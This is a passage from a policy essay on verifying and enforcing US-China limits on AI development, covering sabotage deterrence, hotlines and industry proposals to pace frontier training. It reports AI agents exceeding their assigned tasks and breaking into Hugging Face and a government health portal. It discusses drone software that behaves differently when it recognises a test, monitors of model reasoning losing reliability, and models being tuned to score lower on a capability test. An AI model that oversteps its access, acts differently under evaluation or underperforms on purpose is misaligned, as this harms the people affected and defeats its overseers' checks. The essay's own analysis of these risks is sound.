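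His first warning applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security to AI. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might want to know how many chips a country has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. The same information would show how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis and which sites do military work. Daley proposes monitoring equipment that releases only the fact the treaty requires, such as whether a run stayed below the limit, and lets the inspected country check what other information left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but have not shown that they could do so across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

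The second warning is that AI can improve both monitoring and spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the general argument that new technology does not always make arms control easier, because information that exposes cheating may also give a military advantage. Daley gives the example of a series of simple compliance reports that, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and power use, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and when its next model is due. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. A treaty can limit how long inspectors keep data and provide for tests of what repeated questions reveal, but it cannot control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

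Daley's third warning, drawn from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that politicians would decide what chance of catching a cheater is good enough, as they did when they haggled over whether to have three inspections or seven. During the test-ban debates, scientists showed that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of the ban treated this as proof that verification was impossible, while supporters stressed how difficult and risky hiding a test this way would be. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise point to any possible evasion and demand more inspections.

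Governments accept widely varying standards of verification. Uppsala University (2026) finds that nearly 40 per cent of arms-control agreements have no oversight. But the right standard depends on the reward for cheating. In the earlier numerical example of Coe and Vaynman's model, a 33 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme was enough to deter it. If the weapon were worth twice as much to the cheater, the required chance would rise to 89 per cent. A treaty on ordinary frontier models could therefore work despite gaps in verification that would ruin a treaty on superintelligence.

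Daley's main concern is that the three problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians in the rival country then demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. He suggests that scientists from both countries test monitoring methods together before negotiations begin, using evasion scenarios agreed in advance, and publish how uncertain the results are. Similar work for the nuclear test ban took two decades, and an AI version would have to move much faster. Daley expects joint testing to slow the cycle but not end it. Governments can break the cycle by asking for less access, as the INF negotiators did.

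Fast detection also matters because the developer may already have copied the model if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after it has finished. Other governments would have more options if inspectors found the run in its first week.

### Why a weapon's software is harder to check

A frontier training run fills a building for months, but the software that lets a drone choose its own targets can run on a cheap, low-power chip inside the drone. Satellites, electricity records and chip registers would therefore reveal almost nothing about whether an army was obeying a ban on autonomous attacks.

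Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts checking an AI model with INF inspections, where neutron readings could distinguish even two missiles with an identical first stage. A model's weights and code emit nothing that would show whether it will attack without permission.

Even if inspectors confirmed that a drone waited for a human to approve every strike, its owner could install different software the next day, perhaps by radio and on thousands of drones at once.

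Inspectors could store a hash of a drone's approved software and check later whether it still matched. But they would have to rely on the drone's own processor to report what it was running, and legitimate updates would also change the hash. Ukrainian manufacturers revise their drones within weeks, so inspectors would have to keep examining new versions during a war. Armies would be very reluctant to allow this, because an enemy could use the code to learn how to jam or deceive the weapon.

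Testing the drone's behaviour would not expose its code, but the software may recognise a test. Help Net Security compares this with malware that stays inactive when it detects a security researcher's computer and attacks only real targets. A drone could wait for permission on the test range but act without it after losing its radio link over a battlefield.

Armies could keep tamper-evident records of who approved each strike. These records might help a government show that a person approved a particular attack, but the same government would control the equipment that made them. The drone is often destroyed in the strike, so investigators may have nothing to check the records against.

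Help Net Security suggests starting verification with the computing power that countries use for military AI. Monitoring it might reveal the development of a large model for military planning, but would be much less useful for detecting a targeting program, which can be small enough to train on hardware that no treaty would track. Inspectors could more easily check physical limits, such as a cap on how many armed drones of a certain range a country keeps near a border. These limits would apply to remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones, so armies would have to give up far more than they would under a ban on autonomous attacks.

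## What if a state cheated, withdrew or stayed out?

Inspectors who found a forbidden training run could report it, but they could not shut it down. Within a country, a court can send police to close an illegal factory. No authority can do this to the United States or China, and each can veto action by the UN Security Council. Bernard Baruch's 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy included punishments that no country could veto, but the UN never adopted it.

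In a 1961 article, the strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of discovery deters a violator only if it also expects a response whose harm outweighs the gain from cheating. Often no such response comes. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was rearming but lacked the political will to stop it. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, giving other governments more than three years' warning before it tested a bomb in October 2006.

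The other parties would therefore have to enforce an AI treaty themselves. They could leave the treaty and race again, impose economic sanctions, cut off the supply of chips, or threaten to sabotage the violator's project.

### Leaving the treaty

A threat to leave the treaty if a rival cheats is credible, because in an assurance game the best response to a rival that races is to race too. A government can also carry out the threat alone. But it deters cheating only if the country that complied could catch up. If a treaty capped training runs but let each country keep its chips, developers might restart within weeks. If the treaty had required the world's training chips to be scrapped, a compliant country would first have to make new ones, while a cheater that had hidden some could already be training.

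A government could keep a reserve of chips and trained staff in case a rival cheated or withdrew, but the rival could not tell whether the reserve was for retaliation or for the government's own breakout from the treaty.

Withdrawal is also a drastic response to a small violation, since it frees both sides from every limit. A treaty could allow smaller responses, such as letting the side that complied do one training run as large as the forbidden one. That would punish the cheater for seeking an advantage, but if large models are dangerous in themselves, it would also create a second dangerous model.

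### Sanctions and the supply of chips

Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them as well, so the threat is believable only if its leaders seem willing to accept that harm. The United States and China trade so much that sanctions between them would hurt both, and China could retaliate by withholding rare earths. Sanctions also take years to work, which is too slow to stop a training run that takes months.

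A threat of sanctions must come with a believable promise to lift them, because a government that expects sanctions whatever it does has little reason to comply. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. As Ferguson recounts, the first Trump administration abandoned the deal and restored sanctions, which freed Iran to resume the restricted work.

Denying a violator chips and chipmaking equipment is a narrower measure. Washington has restricted sales of both to China since 2022, so the threat is credible. Dodge and Hochberg, who prefer such controls to any treaty, cite estimates that the West's control over the key technologies has a "half-life" of five to ten years. If so, between a quarter and a half of that control would remain after a decade. The restrictions also encourage China to shorten that time by building its own industry.

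Denying a violator new chips also leaves it with the ones it already has, and it may be able to do more with them than expected. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained R1, a model it released in January 2025, for under $6 million, though such figures usually leave out the cost of earlier experiments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as "incredibly inventive" despite having far less computing power than their American rivals.

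Chip controls are also an awkward way to enforce a treaty, because if Washington already withholds the best chips, it has little left to threaten to take away. Ferguson mentions proposals to give up the controls in exchange for an AI safety treaty, which he considers unwise. Under such a deal, China would have something to lose by cheating, but every chip it bought would add to the stock it could use in a breakout. Selling China inference-only chips would ease this problem if engineers could make them hard enough to convert to training.

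Denial is an option mainly available to the United States. If an American company broke the treaty and the US government protected it, China would have few comparable ways to respond.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Both powers could threaten sabotage. That threat is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals would respond to any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage.

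They reason that a state with sole control of a superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, who could not rely on its promises not to. The rivals would therefore spy on its projects and disable any that seemed close to success. Expecting this, the state would not try to build one alone. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities, giving the state a chance to back down at each step.

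Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat of sabotage is believable because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default outcome. It says states could make this outcome more stable by improving their ability to see and disrupt each other's AI development.

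The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Like the ABM Treaty, both arrangements depend on each side remaining vulnerable to attack. Under MAIM, states would avoid protecting their data centres too well and would build them far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians. They would threaten to stop a rival's project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as under MAD.

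Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think MAIM is too different from nuclear deterrence to work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, its source is usually obvious, and retaliation is almost certain to succeed. AI development has no equally clear moment that calls for a response, and nobody knows whether sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on identifying the attacker, because a developer who expects sabotage from somebody already has a reason to hold back. That answers the point about deterrence, but a victim that cannot identify its attacker may retaliate against the wrong country.

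Another dispute concerns the red line, the act that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react, and that developers will automate their research gradually, with no single step that clearly justifies an attack. He would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of computing power. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can agree on earlier lines and that some ambiguity is useful. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies.

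Even a clear limit is useless if states can't tell when a rival has broken it. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warns that counting chips and data centres would miss advances in algorithms, and notes that DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials. An intelligence agency could also mistake a new cloud-computing service for a rush to build superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival runs a secret project in one year out of twenty. If agencies detect 90 per cent of these projects but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years, only about a third of their alarms are real.

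Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say any race for superintelligence would create it. They argue that clear threats, inspections and regular talks would make a mistaken attack less likely than if states were left to guess. This is a good argument for inspections and talks but a weaker one for threats because, as Abecassis points out, a state using threats to obtain inspections would first need the information from those inspections to aim its threats well.

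Sabotage may also do too little. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably disabled only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to the last good copy. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China sabotage each other constantly, and AI progress slows but does not stop. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals destroy it, so it may as well try.

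A simple calculation shows how demanding this makes deterrence. If success is worth *V*, the project costs *c* and sabotage works with probability *s*, a government that is indifferent to risk goes ahead when

(1 − *s*) × *V* > *c*

With *V* at 100 and *c* at 5, sabotage deters only if it works more than 95 per cent of the time. If successful sabotage also caused further damage worth 50, a success rate of about 63 per cent would be enough, but the attackers would then be threatening something closer to war. Cautious leaders might give up at lower success rates. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM could help even if it didn't stop a state determined to race, because protecting the project would slow it down and refusing inspections would reveal the state's intentions.

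Either country might also doubt that the other would dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

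In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison looks weaker now, because the United States went to war with Iran in 2026 and, in Ferguson's judgement, lost. Unlike Iran, China also has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate.

Some of the critics would rather make a rival's success less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, so that the United States could withstand a rival reaching AGI first. Resilience lowers *V*, the prize in the formula, so less punishment is needed to deter a rival from pursuing it. But resilience cannot protect a country from a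 superintelligence that escapes everyone's control.

### Can the others act in time?

A violator attempting a breakout needs time to build a decisive capability. The other countries need time to detect the attempt, agree on what it means and act. Enforcement can work only if

detection + agreement + response < breakout

Suppose a dangerous system takes 10^27 FLOP to train when the treaty begins, and the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. Each H100 runs at 40 per cent of its top speed, as in the earlier examples. The table shows how long training would take.

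| Time since the treaty began (illustration) | 20,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,450 days | 290 days | 29 days |
| 1 year | 480 days | 96 days | 10 days |
| 2 years | 160 days | 32 days | 3 days |
| 3 years | 54 days | 11 days | 1 day |

The first two columns show numbers of chips that inspectors might plausibly miss. The last column covers a government that openly seizes the data centres on its territory.

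If the other countries took 30 days to detect a violator's training run, 60 to agree on a response and 30 to act, they would need 120 days in all. About ten months after the treaty began, a violator with 100,000 hidden chips could finish the run in less time than that. One with 20,000 could do so after a little over two years, and a government that seized a million chips could do so from the first day.

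These times are too short in that a real project also needs experiments, failed runs and further training, and a million chips would waste much of their capacity on a single run. A ban on research into training methods would also slow the yearly fall. But AI systems that automate research could speed up the final stage. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that this stage would end before rivals had time to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it lasting months to years.

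Reaching agreement would probably take the longest. The disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and Russia's new missile each lasted five years or more. The parties could save time by listing the response to each violation in advance. But false alarms would also trigger automatic responses, so the safest responses are ones the parties can reverse, such as halting chip deliveries.

A notice period for lawful withdrawal doesn't add much warning. The ABM and INF treaties let a party leave on six months' notice. That is longer than 120 days, but it helps only if the departing country keeps to the limits until the notice runs out.

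### Would Beijing cheat, and would Washington stay?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while Communist Party officials would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They say China has done this with trade agreements, and they compare it with Germany under the Versailles Treaty and with the Soviet Union. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind in hardware and in the most capable models.

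The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a closed state can cheat on a huge scale. But a country short of advanced chips would struggle to win an AI race by hiding some of them. China also has the means to restrain its companies. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Chinese regulators already require developers to register and test models, though it is unclear whether the government would apply such limits to its own projects.

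Chinese officials have their own reasons for distrust. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Courts can make an American company obey a treaty, but they have not stopped presidents from withdrawing from one. In 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of trying to contain and suppress China, and Beijing sees the chip controls as part of that effort. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. An official in Beijing who read that could easily see a proposed pause as a way to preserve the American lead.

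The usual reply is that rivals don't need to trust each other if each can detect cheating and protect itself in time. The payoffs in the earlier race example show how much this could help. At a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, a government needed to be 62 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. That assumed the cheated side would find out too late. If instead there is a probability *d* that it finds out in time and both sides end up in an ordinary race, the required confidence falls to

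62% × (1 − *d*)

If *d* is 80 per cent, a government should accept the treaty even if it is only about 12 per cent confident in the other side.

Analysts disagree about whether *d* could be that high. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the ordinary economy, and that verification has worked under those conditions. Vaynman and Volpe, in the essay collection that Kreps and colleagues contributed to, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors would have to see both military and economic secrets. Current practice supports Vaynman and Volpe, since companies train frontier models in the same data centres that serve their customers.

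### What a treaty could cost

The most direct danger is that one side complies and the other doesn't. The harm would depend on how far ahead the complying side is. *America First*, an online essay, says that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could slow down alone. If so, the United States could withstand some Chinese cheating for a while, but its lead would shrink the longer it waited.

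A treaty can also make a government feel safer than it is. If officials believe *d* is 80 per cent when it is really 20 per cent, they will sign with only 12 per cent confidence in their rival when they should require 49 per cent. They might also cut the intelligence work and defensive research that would warn them of a mistake. Dodge and Hochberg say that earlier treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, while less scrupulous opponents kept learning.

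Besides leaking secrets, inspections could help an attacker. Ferguson warns that they would create opportunities to develop cyberweapons. The danger grows if states enforce the treaty by sabotage, because they could pick targets from a complete register of a country's data centres, with their power supplies and network connections.

A freeze would favour whoever was ahead when it began. Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM would lock in the current balance of power and prevent the United States from using AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. A treaty would do the same, and China might object just as strongly to permanent second place. Countries with no frontier developers would have even more reason to object.

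Whoever enforced the limits would also gain power. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They expect companies to join partly because members could charge governments higher prices and non-members might lose access to valuable markets. Those incentives would help enforcement, but the same companies could use the rules against competitors. A strict pause raises a harder problem, because if a single international body controlled the only chips able to train better models, anyone who captured that body could develop them without competition. Requiring several governments to approve each training run would reduce this risk but would also slow the response to a violation.

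### Countries outside the agreement

The United States cannot cut off a country's supply of advanced chips by itself. It needs help from the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, whose companies control key steps in production, and from South Korea, which makes much of the memory. The Dutch government has blocked sales of the best chipmaking machines to China since 2019, under American pressure. These countries lose business when they comply, and China can retaliate against them. They would want a say in what counted as a violation, so agreeing on any response would take longer.

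Taiwan is the most delicate case, because cutting off a state's chip supply would depend on factories there. A Chinese blockade or invasion could stop those factories from supplying anyone. A dispute over a training run could therefore become a crisis over the island.

Ferguson names Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several private companies among those pursuing advanced AI, and doubts that the United States or China would accept limits while these others continue. For now, few of them could assemble enough chips to train a dangerous system. But in the illustration above, after three years 20,000 chips would be enough to train one in less than two months, and many governments could afford that many. Companies might also move to a country that had stayed out of the treaty.

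The suppliers could keep chips from such countries more easily than from China. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Countries would need some reward for accepting such limits. India, for example, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974.

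Access to approved models or computing power might persuade more countries to join, but it could also help them develop their own. Dodge and Hochberg cite the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, which shared civilian nuclear technology but sometimes helped countries that wanted weapons.

Russia has a weak AI industry but a huge nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a country might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Moscow would have little reason to fear a treaty that stopped everyone from building a superintelligence, but a great deal to fear from one that let Washington and Beijing build it together.

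## Can agreements short of a treaty slow the race?

The United States and China are far from an AI treaty, but they have begun to take smaller steps together. Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measures" for voluntary steps, such as a hotline, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capability. Some leaders of American AI companies have also proposed slowing down, mostly by agreement with their competitors. None of this requires either government to admit the other's inspectors, so it could start much sooner than a treaty.

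### Two Cold War precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed about half a day to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages. The following June, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link, which carried typed messages between teleprinters by cable, with a radio circuit as a backup. The agreement required each government to keep its own end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require leaders to send messages or to tell the truth in them.

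The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to the ship's aid. According to an article in War on the Rocks (2026), Washington used the link again in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and it led in 1987 to permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals. Since 2013 the centers have also handled cyber crises, and in October 2016 President Barack Obama used the link to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. But the hotline didn't prevent an American nuclear alert in 1973, and nobody can show that a war would have broken out without it.

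The Incidents at Sea agreement, which American and Soviet naval leaders signed in Moscow in May 1972, dealt with dangerous behaviour between their navies. By the late 1960s their warships were following each other so closely that they sometimes collided, as the American destroyer Walker did with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions in agreed codes, and give several days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping. It also forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

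American naval officials credited the agreement with making dangerous encounters rarer, and the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan led to the suspension of many other contacts. Incidents still happened, including one in February 1988 when two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The agreement also did not limit how many warships either country could build, and the Soviet navy grew through the 1970s.

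Such rules are easier to apply at sea than to AI. A captain can see whether another ship's guns are pointing at him, and he knows whose ship it is. Officials who find an AI agent inside a government network may not know who is running it or whether anyone ordered it to break in. A hotline would at least let them ask the other government. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. If that account is right, the two countries already need a quick way to check such reports.

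Crisis communication channels help only if both governments answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments can also easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement.

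### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China reached their first agreement on AI in November 2024, when they stated that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials from the two countries had met in Geneva that May to discuss the risks of AI, but no regular talks followed.

Talks resumed in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider trade consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive.

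The U.S. and Chinese governments published separate accounts of the Washington summit. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would meet again by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. It also claimed that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

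The Chinese account kept the term AI and mentioned continued dialogue. It also made two points of its own: the countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and AI must stay under human control. Both governments confirmed the incident channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Two days after the summit, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), so it was evidently not presenting the dialogue as a way to slow down.

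The channel would need reporting rules and technical staff as well as a secure line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and employ technical staff to handle the reports. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to computers in either country. Australia said this had already happened there, when an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

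Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, reported by the state-run Global Times (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The account did not mention military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry reported Trump's call for cooperation on "super intelligence" but described no specific mechanism.

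American officials claimed more the next day. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

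Bessent's wording also leaves its scope unclear. He first referred to "any" military decision but later said that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The second version would allow a commander to launch an operation and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Neither army would have to change much to comply. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, notes that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand the use of military AI and drones.

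| Date | What the two countries agreed | Where the commitment appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Statement by both presidents |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Separate accounts from both governments |
| 19 November 2026 | No specific new AI measure | Chinese account of the meeting |
| 19 November 2026, according to Bessent | Humans take part in military decisions that AI makes | An American television interview the next day |

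None of these is a signed treaty. The two governments agree about the September measures, so those are better established than anything Bessent described after Shenzhen.

VOA had expected the next round of AI talks around the time of the Shenzhen summit. The presidents discussed AI there, and Washington might count that as the promised exchange. By 25 November, however, there was no clear public sign that officials had held a separate session of the dialogue or that the incident channel was working. Trade officials moved faster, with a new working group meeting in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss farm products. China's commerce ministry also called those exchanges "candid, in-depth, and constructive", according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where a decision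 on tariffs is also pending.

None of these measures limits what either country may build or provides for verification. Both countries could keep every promise in the table and still train larger models as fast as they can. In an assurance game, each side needs confidence that the other will show restraint, and a hotline does little to create that confidence because neither side has promised any restraint. A hotline might still affect the race indirectly if each government learned about the other's accidents. Both might then raise their estimate of the danger, and in the earlier illustration a higher perceived risk made restraint more attractive. But this would require both governments to report embarrassing failures honestly, which neither has yet promised to do.

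### Why the governments refuse to slow down

American officials mostly cite China as their reason. In June, Bessent called the United States the world's AI leader, said China was "trailing substantially", and added that Washington wanted to keep its lead. That month's episode of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) included a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose" the AI arms race. After Shenzhen, Bessent also argued that attackers were using dangerous Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

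Trump also worries about the cost of regulation, and told reporters that he was open to reasonable regulation but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that AI had some bad elements and needed watching. He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but did not name any.

Beijing's position is less clear. Xi has repeatedly asked for international rules, most recently at a conference in Shanghai in July, but he has not offered to slow Chinese development. China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. When the head of an American company proposed a slowdown in September, Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and preserve an American monopoly. Alberto quotes the passage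 in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Global Times is party-controlled, but its opinion isn't a government decision. Still, the proposal gave Chinese readers some grounds for that suspicion.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Until 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that careful companies could get others to compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that developers improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

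Two developments persuaded him. Companies were increasingly using AI to build the next AI models, and in July OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task in a security exercise and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

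The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, each developer would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, similar to what employees have, so they could check whether it was following its own safety rules. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need their governments' help with some of this because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

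Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The evaluators alone don't slow anyone down, but they are useful even without the later steps because they could give competing companies the same assurance that inspectors would give governments.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to pace it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that companies set together could favor the leaders over their smaller competitors. This is a good reason for governments to set or at least approve the limit, but it doesn't show whether a slower pace would be safer.

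Amodei would limit how much American companies slow down, because he argues that Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow by more than their lead over China. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" through tighter chip controls and stronger measures against the theft and copying of American models.

### Pachocki's common limit

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers could agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for the tools that look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expects those tools to become less reliable as models improve. He also thinks AI could make fundamental advances in training methods as soon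 as 2027.

The limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

A perfect predictor would score 0, and one that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would score 0.69. Pachocki expects the next "transformative capabilities" to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

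Unlike a cap on training compute, this limit on perplexity would not loosen as training methods improve, because it depends on how well a model predicts, regardless of how much compute the developer used. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, prefers perplexity to compute for that reason.

However, two companies' scores are hard to compare because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms for the whole passage add up to −91 for both. If one model divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 182, they score 0.70 and 0.50 per token. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the threshold than they are. OpenAI employees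 replied that the company had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for this is easy. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove much of the discrepancy, but companies would also have to test their models on the same text.

A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki says that it misses the large gains from reasoning, according to Mint's *Explained*. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same in Pachocki's figures, though the later model came almost three years afterward and is far more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 could have allowed almost all of that progress. Scores have improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so the limit would restrain more now, but developers could still move their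 effort to later stages of training, as they have largely done already. The research firm SemiAnalysis projects that by late 2026, pretraining will take only 7 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute, down from 67 per cent in early 2024.

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, adds that a developer could easily make a model score worse on the test without losing much of the capability it cares about. He would rather cap compute or delay the use of new models. He also thinks that limits on finished models let companies accumulate better training methods, which China might steal, and that this would end the slowdown suddenly. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but he agrees that a limit on pretraining alone isn't enough.

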